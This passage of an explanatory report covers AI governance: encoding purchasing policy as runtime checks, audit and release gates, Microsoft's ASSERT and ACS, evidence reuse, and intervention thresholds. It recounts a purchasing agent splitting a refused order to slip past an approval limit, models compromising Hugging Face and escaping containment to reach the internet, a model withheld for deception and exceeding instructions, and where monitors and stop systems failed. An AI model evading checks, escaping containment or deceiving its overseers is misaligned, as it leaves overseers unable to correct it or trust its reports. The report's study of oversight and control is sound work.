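        return CANNOT BE DECIDED
    if the amount is $10,000 or less:
        return COMPLIES
    look up the approvals for this order
    if the lookup fails:
        return CANNOT BE DECIDED
    if a listed manager approved this amount before the order:
        return COMPLIES
    return VIOLATES
```

The check needs the order number, the amount, the approver's identity, the approved amount and the times of both events. All of these must come from systems the agent can't edit.

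The third verdict, undecided, covers cases such as when the approvals register is offline. If the check counted a failed lookup as an approval, large orders would go through during every outage. If it counted the failure as a violation, the audit would record a violation by the agent that nobody had established. Both verdicts hold the order, but a violation goes to the owner of the rule, while an undecided case goes to whoever maintains the register.

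*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a compiler that turns support policies into questions for an agent to settle before it gives up on a customer. The compiler's most important instruction is not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody discussed it. Without it, the compiler turned "enable roaming" into a step that looked settled if the customer was not travelling, even though nobody had asked whether they were. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) takes a more permissive approach for in-car assistants. One example is a rule that closes any window open more than 20% when the air conditioning comes on. If the software can't validate the details of the required action, it drops the action and keeps the rule as advice. That may be acceptable for car windows, but a spending limit handled the same way would become only advice.

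On the toner run, the check returns "violates" for the $12,400 order and "complies" for each order of $6,200, so the split gets through. The repair is to add up the orders on each request:

```
check(order):
    if the amount or request number is missing:
        return CANNOT BE DECIDED
    look up earlier orders on the same request
    if the lookup fails:
        return CANNOT BE DECIDED
    total = this amount + all earlier orders that went through
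    if the total is $10,000 or less:
        return COMPLIES
    look up the approvals for this request
    if the lookup fails:
        return CANNOT BE DECIDED
    if a listed manager approved at least this total before the order:
        return COMPLIES
    return VIOLATES
```

The total excludes refused and cancelled orders. If it included the refused order for $12,400, the agent would need approval to buy even one cartridge on that request.

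A few test cases show what the repair changes. Nobody has approved anything unless the table mentions it.

| Case | Check per order | Check per request |
|---|---|---|
| One order for $12,400 | Violates | Violates |
| Two orders for $6,200 on one request | Complies twice | Complies, then violates |
| The same two orders, after a manager approved $12,400 | Complies twice | Complies twice |
| A $6,000 request on Monday and a new $5,000 request on Wednesday | Complies twice | Complies twice |
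| An order for $6,200 with no request number | Complies | Cannot be decided |
| An employee who needs eighty cartridges files two requests for forty | Complies twice | Complies twice |

The second version still lets the first forty cartridges through, although the employee had already asked for eighty. If the request form stores the quantity as a number, the check can multiply eighty by $155 and require approval before the first order. The check can also fail if the agent submits both orders at the same moment, because each lookup may find no earlier order. To prevent this, the ordering system has to process orders for the same request one at a time.

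Both versions get the last case wrong, and adding another field would not fix this, because two requests for forty might meet two separate needs. The company could have a buyer review a weekly list of similar requests from the same department. A program would then enforce most of the approval clause, and a person would judge the rest afterwards.

### "Supplier ranking must be fair"

The run record has no field for fairness. The finance department might think the fairness clause means that the lowest price wins, while a small supplier might think it means that size doesn't count.

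A program can test part of it. For example, the company could give the agent the same quotes several times with the suppliers' names swapped, and check whether the ranking of the quotes changes. Paul and Nandy (2026) use this approach in *Governance-as-Code* to look for bias in a chatbot's advice. They keep the request the same, vary the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender, and compare eight measurable features of the answers, such as how much they hedge and how strongly they recommend something. They concede that the eight features simplify the problem and will miss other kinds of bias.

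An agent that ranked suppliers on price alone would pass the name-swapping test, but it might put small firms last every time because they can't offer bulk discounts. People have to decide whether that is unfair, and a supplier who disagrees needs someone to complain to. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a clause like this often doesn't belong in a runtime rule, and that forcing it into one can stop legitimate work without making the agent much more trustworthy.

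### When a model drafts the rules

Language models can introduce errors when they translate policy clauses into checks, which is a risk for a company that uses one to translate hundreds of clauses. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. About 37% of the candidate rules for airlines and 13% of those for retail had structural defects. One clause required authenticating the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login.

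A program that used no model found these defects by comparing each rule with the inputs that the tools accept, then repaired or rejected the defective rules. When the remaining rules were enforced, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls (116, down from 353), but its task success did not fall.

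A well-formed rule can still block legitimate work, so Yu and colleagues test new rules on old transcripts. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had completed the task. The purchasing company could likewise test a new check on last quarter's orders before switching it on.

Showing that a rule means the same as its clause is harder. Ideally, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, the two would allow and forbid the same actions in every situation, but nobody can test this directly because the clause is ambiguous. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a program to check draft rules for syntax errors and contradictions. Such a program would not have caught the gap in the first approval check, because that check was consistent.

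*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two tests that come closer. In the coverage test, the system numbers every clause and looks for a rule that represents it. In the faithfulness test, a model receives only the finished rule and describes it in ordinary language, and the system compares that description with the original clause. For the first approval check, the description would be something like "orders above $10,000 need approval". The change from "purchases" to "orders" might have prompted someone in compliance to ask about split orders.

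### Audit-as-Code and Governance-as-Code

The approval check deals with one action at a time. Developers can also write requirements as code that runs whenever someone changes a system, and use the results to decide whether to release the new version. The Institute of Internal Auditors' webinar *Policy-as-Code for AI* (2026) covers how to tell whether controls operate at the point of use and how to prove it.

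*Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) keeps the requirements in a versioned policy file. Small programs collect a fixed set of evidence files, which record, for example, the data's origin, repeat runs and the results of a scan for personal data. A release gate compares the evidence with the policy and returns pass, warn or block, with a list of what to fix.

The gate scores traceability and explainability from 0 to 1, and the minimum score depends on the system's risk. A high-risk system needs at least 0.70 on both, so 0.95 for traceability doesn't make up for 0.65 for explainability. Some failures, such as a leak of personal data or too large a fairness gap, block the release whatever the scores are.

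Muhammad and colleagues also publish an overall readiness score, which combines the risk level with the lower of the two scores. It is easy to misread because it rises with the risk, so if two systems have identical evidence, the riskier one scores higher. The actual decision depends on the minimums and the blocking conditions. The framework is a proof of concept. Its designers evaluated it mostly on synthetic systems and do not present it as ready for production.

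Paul and Nandy's Governance-as-Code does something similar for the technical duties that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems. It has 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules: data lineage (7), output monitoring (5), human oversight (7), robustness testing (9), the risk register (8) and audit logging (7).

Legal standards such as "appropriate levels" of robustness contain no number, so Paul and Nandy require the organisation to declare one and show how it was derived. The threshold is either a minimum for the field or the level the provider claimed in its documentation minus a declared tolerance, whichever is higher. If a provider claimed that its system resists 95% of attacks, with a tolerance of three points and a field minimum of 90%, the threshold would be 92%. All three inputs are stored with their sources, so an assessor who thinks three points is too generous can object to that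 figure.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems that experts had also audited by hand. The first was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day. The framework found the same eight problems as the manual audit. In one, the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it, and over six weeks the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The second system wrote marketing copy, and the framework reproduced all four manual findings.

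The work on the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. The results are promising, but they come from only two systems, and Paul and Nandy don't report a false-alarm rate. Agreement with the manual audit also doesn't rule out problems that both methods missed.

### ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification

Microsoft has released two open-source tools for checks before and during use. ASSERT turns written requirements into tests, and the Agent Control Specification (ACS) attaches policies to points in a run.

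Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the first. A developer describes the intended behaviour in ordinary language, and ASSERT expands it into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which a policy expert can edit. ASSERT then generates test cases, runs them on the agent and records the tool calls. A model then judges each run and cites the behaviour and the action behind its verdict. For the approval rule, the cases might include requests just above and below $10,000, urgent requests, and a request from an employee who suggests placing two smaller orders instead.

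In Microsoft's own validation, the judges agreed with human reviewers in about 80% to 90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with each other in about 90%. However, raw agreement is a poor measure of the judges' accuracy when violations are rare. Microsoft also warns that vague requirements produce vague tests and that an ASSERT result is not a compliance certification.

ACS, which Microsoft (2026) announced in June, enforces rules in live runs. Its documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight points at which the software running the agent can ask for a decision:

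- when a session starts and when it ends
- when input arrives and before output leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call.

A policy check can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to a person for approval, or change it, for example by removing personal data. If the check itself fails, the system should deny the action. The fourth option suits rules that require approval. In the toner run, the ordering system refused the large order. If it had sent the order straight to a manager, the agent would have had less reason to look for another way.

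ACS keeps no memory between decisions. Microsoft explains in its introduction that the host software has to pass in a snapshot with any information about earlier steps that a policy needs. If the purchasing company passes in only the current order, ACS will approve both orders of forty, as the first version of the check did, so the snapshot has to include the earlier orders on the request.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* shows ASSERT and ACS working together on a demonstration banking agent. Nobody was allowed to read or change a sensitive customer's records without verified authorisation. The agent's check worked for deposit accounts, but developers later added loans, brokerage and client records without connecting them to it. ASSERT's test cases exposed the gap. Across 72 prompts, violations fell from 8% to 6% with stronger instructions, a difference of one or two cases,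 and to 0% with a fixed rule in ACS.

The rule tests the risk tier field. As printed, it treats a record with no risk tier as "standard" and lets it through, so a new service that omitted the field could reopen the gap. Returning "cannot be decided" for such a record would be safer.

A second problem was people claiming authority they didn't have. No field separated honest requests from coercive ones. Microsoft compared two fixes, stronger instructions and a model that classified each request. Both cut violations to zero in 120 new test cases. But the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stronger instructions, for instance by refusing them, compared with 27% with the classifier, the same as before the change. A company that counted only violations would have rated the two fixes equally.

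### When old results still count

Rerunning every check after every change takes a lot of resources, so teams reuse earlier results. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that confidence should attach to the evidence rather than the system, and that the evidence must be kept current. If the purchasing company tested for split orders in January and changed the agent's instructions in March, the January result applies only to the earlier version of the agent.

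Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, work out when a stored result may stand in for a new one. They require six conditions:

1. Someone whom the policy authorises for this check signed the result.
2. The terms of the check (its inputs, maximum age and authorised signers) are the same as before.
3. The result comes from the same use, setting and level of risk.
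4. It covers every declared input, and each input is identical to the one in the new version.
5. It has not passed its maximum age.
6. The system passed.

Their release gate determines which checks are mandatory without relying on the scheduling software that selects checks to rerun, and it holds the release if any mandatory check lacks a valid result. A scheduling error can therefore cause delay or extra work but can't let an unchecked version through.

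Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine faults and manipulations on three gates. A gate that relied on the scheduler stopped one, a gate that only verified signatures stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight. Only the full gate caught a model team that signed its own test result and a high-risk system submitted as low-risk. All three gates missed a change to the definition of the groups of people used in the fairness test, because the list of declared inputs didn't include that definition.

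To find out how common such gaps are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control. This tool splits the work of preparing data, training a model and evaluating it into stages, and reruns a stage only when one of its declared inputs changes. The researchers compared the declared inputs with the code and settings that each stage actually used.

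| Rule for reuse | Stage runs avoided | Changes after which a stage reused an outdated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything every time | 0% | 0% |
| Rely on declared inputs | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Add the code that each stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change nobody declared | 45.3% | 0.4% |

The 3.3% of reused results that were out of date were spread across 31% of the projects. Many were harmless. Of 40 the researchers examined by hand, 36 involved a real undeclared input, but only 14 had plausibly changed the output. Evaluation stages had the highest rate, with 4.9% of reused results out of date, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. Automatically adding imported code to the declared inputs removes most of the problem with very little overhead. Counting changes to software libraries and other parts of the environment raises the overall rate from 3.3% to 13.2%.

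One of the projects is the software that the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024 the office changed one line in the script that measures how fair its valuations are. The script was not a declared input, so the tool would have kept the old fairness figures. The office added its scripts to the declarations that August. Before the fix, 83 of 264 changes had led to the reuse of outdated results, but none of the 141 changes after it did.

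Many public projects are coursework or hobbies, and companies may declare their inputs more or less carefully than those projects do. The study covers data pipelines, and an agent probably has more inputs that are hard to declare. The split-order test depends on the model, the instructions, the tools, the spending limit and even the wording of the ordering system's refusal. A company that rents its model can't take a hash of it and may not learn of every update. For such inputs, the main protection is the maximum age in the fifth condition, and a short one is safer.

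Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tested rerunning a random sample of reused checks. With 10% sampling, adding each missing input to the list when it was found removed at most 22% of the outdated reuse, because new gaps kept appearing. They recommend treating a discrepancy as a sign that the whole list of inputs is unreliable.

### Governing only what a machine can check

A company that adopts these tools may neglect what they leave out. Governance-as-Code doesn't cover quality management, registration or the decision on whether a system is high-risk. Yu and colleagues' rules govern an agent's tool calls but not what it tells a customer. A dashboard showing that all 43 criteria have passed looks complete, and Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main risk of their system. The purchasing company could report full compliance with the approval rule for years without anyone examining how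 its agent ranked suppliers.

Policy clauses don't fare well without automation either. When rules that a program could have enforced were only in the instructions, agents broke them in at least a fifth of Hong and colleagues' tasks. Automation can also free people for harder questions. In the chatbot audit, reviewers spent most of their time judging failures instead of collecting evidence. But their total time fell by 54 hours, and nothing indicates that the company spent those hours on the duties that the framework leaves out rather than cutting the budget.

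A better reply is to extend the coverage test to clauses that no program can check. Every clause gets a number and either a rule or a named reviewer with a date, and one report lists them all. None of these studies tested whether organisations would keep such a list up to date, but it takes little effort and shows which clauses have been neglected. In the purchasing company's report, the fair-ranking clause would appear just below the approval rule, with the name of the buyer who reviews a sample of rankings each quarter and a mark against it if the last review was missed.

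## When evidence should trigger an intervention

When the repaired approval check returns "violates" for the second toner order, someone has to decide what happens next. If nobody has settled this beforehand, whoever is on duty has to decide, probably in a hurry while an employee waits for toner.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The signal is the evidence to watch for, and the threshold is how much of it counts. A named decision-maker has a deadline, and a default applies if the deadline passes without a decision. The remaining parts are the action and the condition for resuming normal work. The purchasing company might write two triggers:

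| Part | Holding one purchase | Suspending the agent's right to order |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A "violates" verdict from the approval check, or a flag from the automated judge | Split orders that a reviewer has confirmed |
| Threshold | One | Two within thirty days |
| Decision-maker | The buyer on duty | The head of purchasing |
| Deadline | Four working hours | One working hour |
| Default if nobody decides | The order stays on hold and goes to the buyer's manager | The agent loses its right to order |
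| Action | The ordering system holds the order | Buyers place orders by hand |
| Condition for resuming | A manager approves the full amount, or the buyer records why the flag was wrong | The corrected check catches the confirmed splits in a replay, and compliance staff sign off |

The deadlines differ because a held order does no further damage while the buyer decides what to do with it. The agent keeps buying while the head of purchasing decides whether to suspend it, so the head of purchasing gets only an hour.

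People easily forget to set a default for doubtful orders when nobody is available to review them. Without one, if the buyer has gone home, an order either goes through or waits until Monday, depending on how someone happened to configure the software. The right default depends on which mistake would do more harm. An office can wait for toner, but a hospital whose agent orders dialysis fluid might prefer to let a doubtful order through and examine it in the morning.

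Setting the condition for resuming in advance guards against pressure to restart the agent too early. Once buyers have placed orders by hand for a week, everyone will want the agent back. A company that decides only then what counts as fixed will probably accept less than it would have required at the start.

### The simplest threshold

Suppose an intervention costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the violation is real, and let *p* be the probability that it is real. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Intervening costs *C* either way. Intervening is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, or:

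*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose an improper purchase costs the company $20,000 on average, including goods it can't return and staff time spent sorting out the problem. Holding a purchase costs $200 in delay and staff time, so a hold makes sense when the chance of a real violation is above 1%. Shutting the agent down costs $5,000 while buyers do its work, so a shutdown makes sense only when the chance is above 25%. In the earlier example, only 4.5% of the judge's flags were right, so one of those flags justifies a hold but not a shutdown.

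Over a year, holding all 2,093 flagged purchases would cost about $419,000 and prevent up to $1.9 million in losses. Shutting the agent down after every flag would cost about $10.5 million to prevent the same losses.

A hold also gives time to gather more evidence. In that example, a second check whose errors were unrelated to the first check's left about 130 flags, of which 90 were correct. Each remaining flag then had a 69% chance of being a real violation, which is above the threshold for a shutdown.

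The 25% figure compares a shutdown with doing nothing, but the company has usually already held the purchase. If the hold prevents the whole loss, a shutdown adds cost without reducing the loss further, however certain the violation is. If holds prevent only half the loss, because some goods ship before anyone reacts, a shutdown costs $4,800 more than a hold and saves a further $10,000 if the violation is real. The shutdown is then the better choice when the probability of a violation is above 48%.

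Other assumptions matter too:

- **The intervention works.** If it prevents only a share *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C* / (*eL*). A hold that works half the time needs a 2% chance of a real violation.
- **A correct intervention costs as much as a mistaken one.** If delay does harm only when the purchase was proper, the threshold is *C* / (*C* + *L*). That makes almost no difference to the hold, but lowers the shutdown threshold from 25% to 20%.
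- **One violation is at stake.** If a fault in the agent would cause ten improper purchases before the next review, *L* is $200,000 and the shutdown threshold falls to 2.5%. The probability to compare with it is then the chance of such a fault, which may be lower than the chance that one run broke a rule.
- **The probability is current.** If engineers improve the agent until only 10 runs in 100,000 break the rule, the same judge's flags will be right less than 0.5% of the time. Holding every flagged purchase would then cost more than it saved. The break-even point is about 21 violations per 100,000 runs.

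The rule works worst when the harm is irreversible. A company can cancel an order or dispute an invoice, but it can't retrieve customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger. It may not know whether such a leak would cost $1 million or $100 million. A $5,000 shutdown would be worthwhile if the probability of a leak were above 0.5% at the lower figure or 0.005% at the higher one, and no reviewer can tell those probabilities apart. The rule also relies on average losses, which are less useful to a company that a single loss could ruin. In such cases it is more practical to intervene unless someone can rule out the danger, and to choose an intervention that is easy to undo.

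### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of that kind in August 2026, after a security incident the month before. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had found an AI agent in its systems and contained it. OpenAI later established that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

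At the time, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a broader system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning over the whole run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags a concern.

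If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

So the teams don't have to show that a breach is real before they stop a run. If "conclusively" means 99% sure that the flag is false, they would pause at a 1% chance of a real breach. By the *C*/*L* rule, that makes sense if a breach would do more than a hundred times as much harm as a pause. OpenAI gives no percentage, so two teams could read the word differently. OpenAI also doesn't say what allows a run to resume after a single alert. Because the two half-hours add up, as much as an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause.

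Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total cost is unknown. Unlike the cost of a hold, this cost applies to every monitored run, including those that raise no flag. Monitoring is worthwhile if the losses it prevents across all those runs exceed its cost. That might be easy for the purchasing company to achieve. If its agent's model fees were $30,000 a year, monitoring at the same rate would cost $6,000, less than a third of the loss from one improper purchase.

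### A failed stop and the 35-second halt

The new arrangements partly failed on September 20, when a research model gained access to the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

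The signal arrived well within the August target. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run exceeded it by about two hours. Someone had acknowledged the alert without deciding what to do about it, and the default that should have applied until a decision was made didn't work. A company can test for this weakness with a drill in which it raises a false "violates" verdict on a quiet afternoon, tells the buyer on duty to acknowledge it and do nothing else, and checks whether the order is still on hold the next day.

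By November OpenAI had built a central stopping system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes the steps:

1. A monitor finds a possible problem and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or orders a stop itself.
2. It sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
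3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay lasts at most 35 seconds and occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. OpenAI has applied the system to all research jobs involving its most advanced models and is extending it to others.

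This is a much better default than a shutdown command that may not arrive. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. On September 20, detection alone took up to 15 minutes, and a faster stop would not have shortened that. The system saves the most time when a monitor can order the stop without waiting for a person. OpenAI now does this for at least one signal, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Models train offline, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. That signal needs little interpretation, because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online. A split order is also fairly clear once the check adds up the request, but a person would need to look at an unfair supplier ranking first.

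### What ended OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also paused larger parts of its work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in internal use of one model, and the August post covers the pauses after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the autumn pause. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

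| What stopped | Why | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model, before July 20 | Failures that earlier tests had not captured | New tests, further alignment work, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users; OpenAI then restored limited access |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, in July | The Hugging Face incident | A review of each workload; some resumed under new controls and others needed more changes |
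| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The incident, and early evidence about a new model's hacking ability | More secure research environments, attack tests and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same concerns | Still on hold on August 18, pending smaller runs and more evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, from September 20 to October 1 | The failed containment | OpenAI's conditions were validated fixes and further attack tests; it dropped the training run involved and planned a fresh one |

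Most of the conditions for resuming work concern safeguards, and few concern how the model must behave. The long-running model and the largest planned run are partial exceptions. After the September incident, OpenAI also decided that fixing the environment wasn't enough for the model that had got out, so it planned to train a new one. The purchasing company faces a similar choice after a split order. It can repair only the check, which stops this agent from splitting this kind of order, or it can also change the agent, which looked for a way round a refusal.

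Resuming one workload at a time is a useful practice. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the research most relevant to the problem did not have to wait for other workloads. During the autumn pause, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

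### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while that pause was still in force, news came that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to launch in October and was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that it had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

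This was a release gate, and its mistakes have different consequences from those of an alert. If OpenAI wrongly withholds a model, it loses sales and time, but it can still release the model or a successor later. If it wrongly releases one, customers will have built it into their systems before the fault appears. That asymmetry favours a strict gate, although the commercial cost of withholding a better-performing model is not small.

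Deception is a particularly strong reason to withhold because it weakens the other triggers. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and anyone investigating a flag may rely on the model's account of what it did. In *C*/*L* terms, deception lowers the share of losses that later interventions can prevent.

A purchasing company could apply the same kind of gate to each new version of its agent. A version that finds better prices but misreports its orders to employees more often would fail, even if its overall score had improved. The company should write down the minimum standard for honest reporting before it sees what prices the new version gets, because a good saving makes a poor result on honesty easier to excuse.

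### Triggers based on what a model can do

Alerts and approval checks respond to something an AI system did in a particular run. Developers also have triggers based on what their models can do, even if no model has done any harm. The evidence for these triggers builds up over weeks or months, and people can disagree about it for longer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

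On August 7, 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra on early evidence that it might be Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI was acting on the model's capabilities alone. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. Suitably equipped, the model could discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. By acting on the early evidence, OpenAI responded more than three weeks before the rating was confirmed, though it would have wasted some time if the final assessment had gone the other way.

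Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to apply. The concern is that AI systems which speed up AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

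1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Each condition requires an estimate of something that logs don't record. "Overall capabilities" has no natural unit. The baseline depends on when AI began to contribute much, and the second condition requires a guess about how fast research would have gone without AI.

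Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed that the report showed this. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's tests had become too easy to tell its models apart, and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Tests can stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, so an organisation that uses a test to trigger an intervention needs a replacement ready before that happens.

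In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

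Two reviews followed on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR cautioned that much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

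Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of November 10, it said it had done so. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

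Anthropic and METR reached fairly similar results but differed on when and why. Part of the gap arises because METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities, and AI may speed up the first more than the second. The baselines may also differ. If AI was already helping substantially by October 2025, METR's comparison understates the acceleration since the policy's baseline period.

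Evidence of this quality cannot separate 1.97 from 2. When the range runs from 1.3 to 3, whoever chooses the central estimate decides whether a threshold of exactly two has been crossed. A better trigger would be a set probability that the true figure exceeds two. For example, the policy could require cheaper precautions at a 10% chance and costlier ones at 50%, since under the *C*/*L* rule cheaper precautions need less certainty. On its private August estimate, Anthropic would probably have had to take the cheaper precautions then, even if it was right that the figure was more likely below two than above.

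The word "expects" in the policy already does this in part, because it lets the company act on a forecast. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a measurement, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### Who sets the threshold

An obvious objection to all these rules is that the companies wrote them, interpret them and can change them. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own Critical threshold. The framework committed the company to "halt further development" at that threshold, but only until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model. Read literally, that clause requires OpenAI only to specify the standards before resuming work, though another part of the framework requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk. When OpenAI did act on the Critical threshold, over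 Astra, it slowed development and paused parts of it. It was rewriting the framework at the same time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

The complaint is valid but incomplete, because the thresholds have had some effect. Fortune (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The following month, the company dropped a planned product. Written thresholds also let critics hold a company to a specific commitment. METR and Cotra could dispute Anthropic's position because the policy contained a factor of two, and they would have had much less to dispute in a promise to "monitor acceleration closely".

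A revised threshold isn't necessarily weaker. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, and the August monitoring rules are stricter than the arrangements they replaced. Revisions are suspect when they loosen a threshold just as a system reaches it. To prevent this, a company can keep dated copies of each version, judge evidence by the version in force when it arose, and require approval for looser thresholds from someone who doesn't own the system. In the purchasing company, the head of purchasing could act alone to tighten the rule on split orders but would need compliance staff to agree before raising the number from two to five.

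Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Better internal rules don't resolve this objection because they can't supply an outside authority, though they can leave a record that such an authority could examine.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

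With 2,093 flags and 95 real violations, a reviewer sees about 21 false alarms for every real violation. After a few weeks the reviewer may start to clear flags without reading them. Five minutes of a reviewer's attention costs little compared with a $200 hold, so the *C*/*L* calculation barely reflects this problem until the hold stops working.

Under the adjusted rule, if tired reviewers let half of the real violations through, the threshold for a hold doubles to 2%, still below 4.5%. Holding flagged purchases stops being worthwhile only when reviewers miss more than about 78% of the real violations. That margin is wide, but a company won't know how much of it is left unless it measures how many violations reviewers miss. It can add a few copies of known violations to the queue each month and count how many the reviewers catch. If the number falls, the company can raise the threshold for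 showing a flag to a person, or add reviewers.

OpenAI's staged monitoring also reduces the load, since automated investigators examine most concerns before anyone is paged. But each stage can discard real violations, and the second check in the earlier example lost five of the 95. That trade-off seems good for an office-supplies agent, but perhaps poor for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

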